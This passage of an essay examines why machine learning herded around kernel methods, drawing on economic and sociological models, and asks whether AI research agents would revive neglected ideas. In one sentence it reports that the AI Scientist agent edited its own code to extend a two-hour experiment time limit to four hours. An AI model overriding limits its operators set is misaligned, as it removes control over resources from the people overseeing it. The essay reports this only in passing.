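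Real researchers publish their experiments, which should make cascades less likely, but nobody can check every paper. Bikhchandani and colleagues say this of physicists, and expect a theory's success to depend on the reputation of its early supporters.

A greater problem with the cascade explanation is that cascades are fragile. The cascade in the example rests on two experiments, however many people have joined it. One public result as informative as a single private experiment is enough to make newcomers use their own evidence again. If the kernel era had been purely a cascade, the strong results of convolutional networks on digits in 2003 and on pictures of toys in 2007 should have ended it, at least among people who knew about them.

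### Joining the crowd because it is useful

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist W. Brian Arthur described how a technology can become hard to displace because it grows more useful to each person as more people adopt it. A popular research method has similar advantages, including better software, more courses, more jobs and more reviewers who understand it.

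Suppose half of new researchers prefer kernels and half prefer neural networks. Each gets 10 points from their preferred method or 6 from the other, plus 0.1 for every colleague who already uses the method they choose. At first they follow their own preferences, but they arrive in random order, so one method may get ahead by chance. Once kernels lead by more than 40 people, the advantage of having more colleagues exceeds the 4 points lost by switching, and even those who prefer neural networks choose kernels. From then on the lead can only grow, which is called *lock-in*. The winning method may not be the one that would have served the field best.

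In this model, a larger crowd is harder to break up. With a lead of 60, neural networks would need to improve by more than 2 points to win back the people who naturally prefer them, and by more than 10 to win over the rest. With a lead of 100, those thresholds rise to 6 and 14.

Lock-in fits the end of the kernel era better than a cascade does. Vision researchers had put a great deal of work into hand-designed features, and one of them told Cardon and colleagues that AlexNet more or less threw out ten years of fine-tuning. Only a very large improvement persuaded them to switch to neural networks, and nearly all of them then did so within about two years. Lock-in fits speech recognition even better, because the standard description of the sound was itself designed for Gaussian mixture models.

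Lock-in does not explain the beginning of the era well. Around 1990 neural networks had the larger following at NIPS, along with their own chips and companies. Lock-in should have preserved this lead, but they lost it anyway. Either the SVM's advantages were large enough to overcome a big lead, or the benefits of belonging to a crowd were still small in such a young field.

### Why credit should spread people out

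Ambitious researchers have a reason to avoid a crowded approach. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that scientists who want credit may spread themselves across approaches more sensibly than scientists who care only about the truth.

Suppose kernels have an 80% chance of solving a problem and neural networks have a 20% chance, however many people work on each. If 100 researchers all choose the approach most likely to succeed, they will all choose kernels. But if the people who worked on a successful approach share the credit equally, then with 80 people on kernels and 20 on neural networks, each researcher can expect 1% of the credit for a solution (0.8/80 for kernels and 0.2/20 for neural networks). Nobody gains by switching, so a fifth of the field stays with the less promising approach.

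This arrangement breaks down if an approach has no chance of succeeding until many people work on it. If neural networks needed at least 30 researchers, each of those 30 could expect 0.2/30 = 0.67% of the credit, while each of the 70 working on kernels could expect 1.14%. People would leave, the group would fall below 30, and the rest would have no reason to stay. Building a dataset like ImageNet or a good shared software library may be work of this kind.

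It also breaks down when researchers get credit for each accepted paper rather than for eventual success. Joining a crowd is then an advantage, because more reviewers like the topic and more colleagues might cite the work.

The kernel era fits Kitcher's argument only in part. A minority kept working on neural networks, and one of them, Hinton, later won a Nobel Prize, which is about as much credit as a researcher can get. But hardly anyone entered a neural network in the first two ImageNet contests. Either researchers thought the chance of success was tiny, or they wanted credit they could get sooner.

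### Hearing everyone's results

Faster communication can also lead a field to give up on a good idea. The philosopher Kevin Zollman simulated this in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007). The scientists in his model choose between a familiar method and a new one that is slightly better, test whichever currently looks more promising, and share the results with their neighbours in a network. If they all give up on the new method, nobody produces the results that might change their minds. Communities with fewer links took longer to agree, but more often agreed on the better method.

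Suppose ten groups each try a neural network, which is the better method, but each trial has a 30% chance of a disappointing result. If the groups don't share results, about three will give up, and the chance that all ten do is about one in 170,000. If they pool their results and follow the majority, all ten will usually continue, but there is a 4.7% chance that six or more trials disappoint and all ten give up.

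The risk that every group wrongly gives up on a method after pooling results is greatest when two methods are hard to tell apart. If only 10% of trials gave disappointing results, the chance of all ten groups making this mistake would fall to about one in 7,000.

Some of this resembles the kernel era, when Hinton's Canadian programme, the speech group at Berkeley and the document specialists at Microsoft all kept working on neural networks somewhat apart from the main conferences. But separation also had a drawback. LeCun said that most vision researchers in 2012 had no idea what a convolutional network was, so in that field the larger problem seems to have been that news of good results spread slowly.

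### Letting one side choose the newcomers

In *Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences*, Akerlof and Michaillat (2018) model a field with a better and a worse approach, in which established scientists decide which newcomers get permanent jobs. Scientists never switch approaches, and both groups are equally biased towards candidates who share their approach. The better approach produces better research on average, but any one candidate may be lucky or unlucky.

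Suppose impartial judges would reject 40% of candidates from the side with the better approach and 50% from the side with the worse one. Suppose also that favouritism lowers each judge's rejection rate by a fifth for candidates from their own side and raises it by a fifth for the others. Judges on the better side then reject 32% of their own side's candidates and 60% of the other side's, while judges on the worse side reject 40% of their own and 48% of the other side's. Each candidate gets one judge, chosen at random from the established scientists, so a candidate's chances depend on how many of those scientists are on their side.

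| Established scientists on the better side | Better side's candidates hired | Worse side's candidates hired |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54% | 58% |
| 22% | 56% | 56% |
| 50% | 60% | 50% |
| 80% | 65% | 44% |

The tipping point is

$$\sigma^* = \frac{1}{2}\left[1 - \frac{1-(\alpha+\beta)}{\alpha+\beta}\cdot\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right]$$

where $\alpha$ is the impartial rejection rate for the better side (0.4), $\beta$ is the impartial hiring rate for the worse side (0.5) and $\varepsilon$ is the favouritism (0.2). This gives 22%. If the better approach starts below that share, it dwindles away, even though its research is better and its opponents are no more biased than its supporters. Without favouritism it would always win eventually.

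If better tests let impartial judges reject 57% of the worse approach's candidates instead of 50%, the better approach would grow from any starting share, however small. Akerlof and Michaillat give the example of astronomy, where belief in a moving Earth spread rapidly only after Galileo's telescopes had made the old theory hard to defend.

Medicine had strong tests, but they had little influence on who could practise. In the 1830s the physician Pierre Louis found that pneumonia patients bled early died 76% more often than those bled later. In 1942 a leading textbook still recommended local bloodletting for some patients.

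This model explains the years before 2009 fairly well for image recognition. Small datasets such as Caltech-101 could not show which approach had more potential. ImageNet was a much stronger test, and researchers changed their minds soon after a neural network did well on it. The reports of hostile reviewers at NIPS and CVPR are consistent with favouritism, but they don't measure it.

However, the model describes change that is too slow to match this history. In the model, a field changes only as young scientists replace those who retire, whereas machine learning researchers changed sides in large numbers twice within twenty years. Akerlof and Michaillat suggest that the model could also describe grants and journal reviewing, which would work faster. I think a combination of weak tests and the advantages of a crowd fits the kernel era best, but even that doesn't explain the original move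 away from neural networks, which I would attribute to the SVM's own merits.

### When a star dies

Nobody can run an experiment on a whole field, so in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) used the deaths of eminent scientists as a substitute. They identified 452 eminent life scientists ("stars") who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at an average age of 61. For each paper from a star's own laboratory in the star's last five years, a program found the articles on the most similar subjects, which together formed a small subfield. They compared the resulting 3,076 subfields that lost a star with 31,142 similar subfields whose stars were still alive.

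After a star's death, papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison group, and papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Most of the new papers came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield. These papers addressed the subfield's main questions but drew on more recent work from outside it. The number of papers by non-collaborators that reached the top 1% in citations rose by 38%, while the number in the bottom quarter did not rise.

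Most of the stars had not been blocking outsiders directly. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on a panel awarding federal health research grants, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders preferred not to challenge a famous scientist. The increase was 13% in the subfields of the more highly cited stars, compared with a statistically uncertain 4% for the others. Outsiders also seem to have been less likely to enter when the star's collaborators held influential positions, but the evidence is weaker.

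The outsiders' total output did not grow after the deaths, so they were moving from other work, and the study can't show whether science as a whole gained. Biomedicine is also not much like machine learning, where a student with two graphics cards could disrupt the field while its leaders were still alive. But the study shows that good ideas can stay outside a field for years because the people who have them expect it to receive them badly.

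### Who changed direction after AlexNet?

In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao, Lu and Li (2026) identified the 5,359 machine learning researchers who had published at NIPS or ICML between 2003 and 2012 and tracked their papers at the two conferences until 2022.

The study measured how closely people stuck to their earlier work, using a program that represents the meaning of a paper's title and abstract as a list of numbers. It compared each person's papers from one year with an equally large random sample of their earlier papers, repeated this 1,000 times and averaged the results. The score runs from 0 to 100, and the average was about 41. Someone who began using deep learning on an old problem would get a lower score, because the method had changed.

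They then compared researchers with themselves in different years, controlling for their previous results and co-authors. After 2012, a 10-point increase in persistence was associated with about 0.28 more papers a year, but those papers ranked 1.8 percentile points lower in citations among papers at the same conference. This drop was close to zero until 2015 and reached 2.8 points by 2022. About a fifth of it came from the declining popularity of old topics.

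Bao and colleagues found that previously successful researchers and long-established teams changed more slowly. For individuals, persistence was linked more to how much they published than to how often they were cited. Each extra paper in the previous year was associated with about three more points of persistence, while moving from the least to the most cited position was associated with only 1.5 more. People with a productive line of work had more to lose by leaving it.

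These are modest correlations. In a separate comparison of 926 matched pairs, the more persistent researchers still published more, but their citation disadvantage was small enough to be due to chance. The score also doesn't distinguish researchers who stayed with kernel methods from those who stayed with neural networks.

The study offers only one clue about why the field neglected neural networks in the first place. Between 2003 and 2012, researchers who kept to the same direction published more papers and had no measurable loss of citations, so they had little incentive to change. They would have had little incentive whether or not the field was missing something, because citations reflect what colleagues find interesting, and those colleagues had crowded onto the same approach.

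### In defence of the crowd

A crowd is often right. In the example with private experiments, four out of five cascades lead to the better method, so a newcomer with no other information should follow the crowd. Concentration also has benefits. Azoulay and colleagues point out that gatekeeping may help a young field build on shared assumptions and methods, and that the prospect of controlling a field might encourage scientists to take risks.

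There is also a selection problem. We ask why researchers neglected neural networks because neural networks later succeeded. Suppose a field in 1998 had 20 unpopular approaches, each with an independent 5% chance of eventually transforming it. Ignoring any particular one would be reasonable, yet there would be a 64% chance that at least one would succeed. Its supporters could then truthfully say that everyone had ignored them, and few people would be interested in similar accounts from supporters of the approaches that failed.

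The historical cases have the same problem. Akerlof and Michaillat chose four examples in which the resisted idea turned out to be better. A fair test of their theory would also need cases in which scientists were right to resist an idea.

Keeping all 20 approaches alive with ten researchers each would take 200 people. In hindsight, ten researchers on the approach that succeeded would have been enough, but only if someone had known in advance which approach that would be.

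### Telling herding from good judgement

The fact that most researchers made the same choice can't settle the matter, since both explanations predict it. They differ in other ways.

| Evidence | If the neglect was justified | If researchers were herding |
|---|---|---|
| New results | Interest grows as the results improve | Interest hardly changes until one result is too large to ignore |
| Private opinions | Most researchers doubt the approach in private too | Many think it promising but work on something else |
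| Separate communities | They independently reach the same verdict | They settle on different methods for no technical reason |
| Results per researcher | Those who stay get less for their effort | Those who stay get more, because easy discoveries remain |

The response to new results was mixed. Work on network architecture at NIPS began to recover around 2010, before AlexNet, which suggests that some researchers were following the evidence. In computer vision, almost all of the change came after AlexNet.

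Private opinions from the time are scarce. The 1995 bet at Bell Labs records only two, and memories collected after 2012 are much less useful because by then people knew that neural networks had succeeded.

Comparing separate communities is a better test. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe an experiment in which people could see which songs others had downloaded. When the researchers ran several separate copies of the market, the popularity rankings had little in common. Bikhchandani and colleagues also describe a natural experiment in surgery. In the late 1960s and 1970s, surgeons removed tonsils six times as often in New England as in Sweden, which is hard to explain by medical differences between the patients.

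Machine learning also had separate communities. Engineers kept using neural networks while researchers at NIPS turned to kernels, but the two groups also worked on different problems, which may explain their different choices of method. Comparing groups that worked on the same task in different countries would be more informative.

One could measure results per researcher from old papers, provided the count included everyone who stayed with neural networks in 1998 and not only the few who became famous. One could also correct for hindsight by listing every method that NIPS papers used in 1995 and had largely dropped by 2005, and checking how many came back. The field's judgement would look fairly good if neural networks were the only one out of thirty to do so, but much worse if five or six others had succeeded once somebody seriously tried them.

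## Would automated AI researchers rescue neglected ideas?

Few people would spend a year testing a method that their field has dropped, but an *AI research agent* might do it cheaply. Such an agent is a language model that repeatedly proposes an idea, writes the code, runs the experiment, reads the result and decides what to try next. According to *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), these systems have moved from demonstrations to producing papers that go to peer review. They could retry neglected ideas, or they could concentrate on fashionable ones even more than people do.

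### Cheap labour without a career

In the 2000s, a student who tried convolutional networks on photographs risked wasting years of work and perhaps losing out on a job. LeCun could not persuade anyone in his laboratory to enter the ImageNet contest. If AI agents had existed then, he could have assigned the task to one.

The old experiments have also become cheap. At the 2026 computing price that Brown and Fogelson used, a training run the size of AlexNet's costs about 50 cents, so agents could retry 200 abandoned ideas at that scale for about $100. They could test the ideas again whenever a new kind of chip came out, since an idea that ran badly on the old chips might run well on the new ones.

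Agents can also search far more of the old literature than a person could read. Rectified units were published by 1969, but few people used them in deep networks until about 2012. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* describes an agent called the Creative AI Researcher, which starts with a graph of concepts from earlier papers and edits it over several rounds to form a proposal. The methods it proposed were more novel than those of The AI Scientist, an earlier agent from Sakana AI, but not significantly more novel than those of another agent built to propose ideas.

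AI has gone further in mathematics, where research doesn't have to wait for laboratory experiments. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that it has already solved some open problems. Clear cases of an AI system reviving an abandoned method are harder to find. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) mentions scientists who pursued lines of inquiry that an AI system had suggested, but following a new suggestion is different from reviving an idea the field had abandoned.

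### A shared judgement and a limited budget

Copies of one model have the same weights, so they will tend to favour the same ideas, unlike human researchers, who have different teachers, memories and rivalries. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that a model trained on the scientific literature may reproduce its consensus even when the consensus is wrong. The training data for a model trained on the machine learning papers of 2005 would include a great deal about SVMs and very little about convolutional networks. Researchers could test for this effect by training a model only on papers from before 2006 and asking it which methods deserved more work.

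Developers also reward agents for high scores on current benchmarks, which can push agents toward popular methods, as career concerns do with human researchers. An agent rewarded in 1998 for transcribing broadcast news accurately would have had good reason to work on Gaussian mixture models instead of neural networks.

Cheap labour doesn't make large experiments cheap, either. The table applies the same 2026 computing price to one test of each of 200 ideas.

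| Size of each experiment | Cost of one | Cost of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | 50 cents | $100 |
| 10²² FLOP, roughly a notable language model of 2023 | $10,500 | $2.1 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP, a very large current model | $105 million | $21 billion |

Some ideas show their full advantage only at large scale, so the $100 version would miss some worthwhile ideas. At larger scales, a person or a model has to choose which ideas to test. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) describes this as a selection problem that remains when reasoning becomes abundant, because every model call and simulation still costs money. *AI Finds A Way* reports that after an experiment hit a two-hour time limit, the AI Scientist edited the code to allow four hours.

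### A thousand agents against five groups

Suppose there are 20 abandoned methods, one of which would now succeed, and nobody can tell which. If a thousand copies of a model all work from the same shortlist of five, drawn up by that model, about 200 copies test each method, and there is a 25% chance that the right one is on the list. Five independent groups, each with its own random shortlist of five, run only 25 experiments in total, but they cover about 15 different methods on average and have a 76% chance of including the right one.

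A little disagreement among the agents would change this. If 20 of the thousand ignored the shortlist and each picked one of the other 15 methods at random, the agents would cover about 16 methods, slightly more than the groups would.

That only helps if the 20 unusual proposals get computing time. If the budget allows 25 experiments, a random draw from the thousand proposals will include, on average, only 0.5 unusual ones. If the same model picks the 25 it rates most promising, it will probably include none. A shortage of computing power can therefore remove most of the variety that many agents would otherwise produce.

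The example assumes that no shortlist is better than chance. A model whose shortlist included the right method 80% of the time would beat the five groups, so good judgement can make up for a lack of variety.

### How varied are the ideas?

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), over 100 natural language processing researchers wrote new research ideas or reviewed ideas without knowing whether a person or a language model had produced them. The reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel than the experts' but slightly less feasible. The study also found that the model's ideas were repetitive as a group, even though each could look original on its own.

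Even the novelty was a poor predictor of results. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 experts to carry out randomly assigned ideas, some from people and some from a model. Each spent more than 100 hours on the work and wrote a short paper. When other researchers reviewed the papers blind, the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

Different models may also repeat one another. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. They measured how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. In 79% of cases, answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, so Jiang and colleagues warn that combining several models may not produce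 real variety.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) show in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the comparison behind these figures was too easy. The original study compared the answers with answers to unrelated requests, which have a similarity of only about 0.11. Two answers to the same request typically score 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express quite different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs score above 0.8, compared with 61% of the original study's pairs. Some excess similarity therefore remains, but much less than first appeared.

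About four fifths of the metaphors that Schaeffer and colleagues collected from 15 models compared time to a river, but people have made that comparison since Heraclitus. Nobody knows how people would have scored, because the researchers gave up on collecting human answers when they suspected that language models had written most of them.

In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied scientific hypotheses, which are more relevant here than metaphors. They gave language models puzzles from recent papers in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and 6,749 scientists who had written the papers rated the models' hypotheses. Ordinary language models converged on similar hypotheses. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, produced hypotheses as varied as the scientists' own. This weakens the case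 for amplification, but because people supplied the puzzles, the study doesn't show whether the models would choose equally varied questions.

Every model proposed *null hypotheses*, which say that an expected effect is absent, far less often than people did. The revival of neural networks depended partly on an idea of this kind, that bad local minima would not be a serious problem in large networks.

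### Does variety improve the results?

The largest study of variety in research agents used MLE-bench, a set of 75 past machine learning competitions from the website Kaggle. Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025), in *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, analysed 11,000 attempts by agents built on six language models. They looked at the first few ideas in each attempt and measured how evenly these were spread over different types of machine learning model:

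$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of ideas that use type $k$. If an agent uses four types equally often, $H$ is 2. If it uses one of them 85% of the time and the others 5% each, $H$ is about 0.85.

Agents with more varied ideas won medals more often, with a correlation of 0.57. But the stronger language models also produced more varied ideas, so variety may not have been the cause. To test this, the researchers ran one model, DeepSeek R1, on 22 of the competitions and changed only whether the instructions encouraged different ideas or asked for similar ones.

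| How the agent searches | Medal rate, varied ideas | Medal rate, similar ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Always builds on its best program so far | 45.5% | 38.6% |
| Sometimes returns to less promising programs | 47.0% | 38.6% |

Roughly half the loss came from two competitions in which the agents repeatedly tried to use the same language model, T5, and ran out of time. Agents with more varied ideas sometimes failed with T5 too, but then succeeded with something else. Variety helped partly because agents that couldn't carry out one idea had others to try, and this benefit would shrink if they were better at programming. Audran-Reiss and colleagues think the choice of ideas may still matter more as programming improves, but because it would help agents search the possible solutions efficiently.

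Even the varied agents stayed close to current practice. One agent built on OpenAI's o3 model chose boosted decision trees or convolutional networks for 70% of its first ideas. A more varied agent most often chose convolutional networks, Transformers, boosted trees and combinations of methods. Neither agent had SVMs among its five most common choices. Choosing among popular methods is sensible in a competition with a 24-hour limit, but it doesn't amount to searching for neglected ones.

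*FML-bench* (2025) supports part of this result. Among agents using the same language model, those that explored more widely tended to do better. When the same agent was run with different language models, variety alone did not determine performance, because models also differ in how well they reason and write code. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports results for seven agents on this benchmark's 18 research tasks. The differences between the leading agents were small compared with the variation between repeated runs, so it is hard to tell which search method works best.

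Such comparisons take a lot of computing time. The 11,000 attempts on MLE-bench used 264,000 hours of graphics card time, about 15 times what Krizhevsky's two cards could have provided in a year, and they ran on much faster chips.

### What scientists do with AI now

AI tools have already had some effect on which topics scientists study. Hao, Xu and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, used a language model to find AI-assisted work among 41.3 million research papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations as those who didn't. But AI use was associated with a 4.63% reduction in the range of topics scientists collectively studied and a 22% reduction in their engagement with one another's work.

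Researchers probably move towards areas with plenty of data because AI tools work best there. The University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* describes the result as "lonely crowds" around popular topics. A reduction of less than 5% is modest, though, and people who take up AI may differ from their colleagues in other ways. The study also covers several decades of AI tools, most of which were nothing like autonomous agents.

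In *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK. The scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and that they spent most of that time on more research. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection.

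Neglected ideas might join the queue of untested hypotheses. Gamble (2026) reports in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* that about half of the scientists surveyed said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, although most also reported broader and more ambitious research agendas. The survey didn't measure how good the untested hypotheses were. It also recruited participants through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users.

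AI research should have a shorter queue for experiments than biology, because a computer can run the whole experiment. But Codreanu told Gamble that computational fields are still limited by computing power, the cost of large simulations, and the supply of good data and benchmarks.

Scientists also let AI influence which questions they study. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. When exploring new directions, the scientists often asked it to propose what to investigate. If thousands of people ask the same few models what to investigate, popular suggestions could spread much faster than they did through conferences.

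Users may also avoid the problems where they most need help. In an Anthropic study of about 207,000 research sessions, scientists used the company's Claude models most for tasks the models already did well, not for the problems the scientists considered hardest, according to Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026).

### Designing for variety

The easiest remedy is to give each agent different instructions. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), a study of ideas for new products, assigning models different personas and practical constraints made their ideas significantly more varied, but telling an agent to keep making its ideas bolder reduced variety. The table shows diversity as one minus the average similarity.

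| Who does what | Diversity |
|---|---|
| An agent refines its ideas twice to make them bolder | 0.575 |
| A person picks the problem and an agent solves it | 0.739 |

People working without AI still produced the most varied ideas, so letting a range of people choose the problems may be worth the cost.

Changing the instructions may alter the wording more than the ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose, or to write as a poet known for startling images. The most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas, which gives less weight to rare ones, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

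Developers can also train models to explore. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) did this with a small model, partly by making it take unfamiliar actions early in training. The model's coverage of seven kinds of research rose from 0.74 to 0.94 on a 0-to-1 scale. Coverage was about 0.10 lower without the unfamiliar actions. This is better evidence than the result of changing a prompt because the experiment isolated one cause, but it measured proposals rather than discoveries.

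Several agents could discuss ideas before choosing. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) reports that a virtual community of agents scored 5.24 for novelty, compared with 4.94 for a single AI Scientist. The gain is small, and *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) cites work in which agents that interacted settled on similar ideas too early, much as the well-connected scientists did in Zollman's simulations. It therefore seems safer for agents to write their proposals before they see one another's.

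The judge that scores hypotheses matters as much as the agents. Bao, Wu and colleagues found that language models used as judges gave most hypotheses similar, moderately high scores, and that when rating novelty they strongly favoured hypotheses from language models. A model trained on experts' preferences predicted those preferences up to 27% better than leading judge models. But the experts preferred familiar, probable hypotheses to novel ones, so a judge that imitates them well could also reproduce their fashions.

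One way to avoid this is to reserve some experiments for places where nobody expects to find anything. *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery* (2026) illustrates why, using agents that search for the equation behind a set of measurements. Such an agent normally prefers simple equations and measures where the leading candidates disagree. If the early measurements miss a narrow peak, the leading candidates are all smooth curves that agree where the peak lies, so the agent has no reason to measure there. When the language model Sonnet 5.5 spread at least three measurements across the range, it found the true equation in all ten trials.

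This system had only three variables, but the same approach would help in the example of the 20 abandoned methods. If the agents ran 20 of the 25 experiments on the five shortlisted methods and the other five experiments on methods drawn at random from outside the shortlist, they would test about nine methods instead of five.
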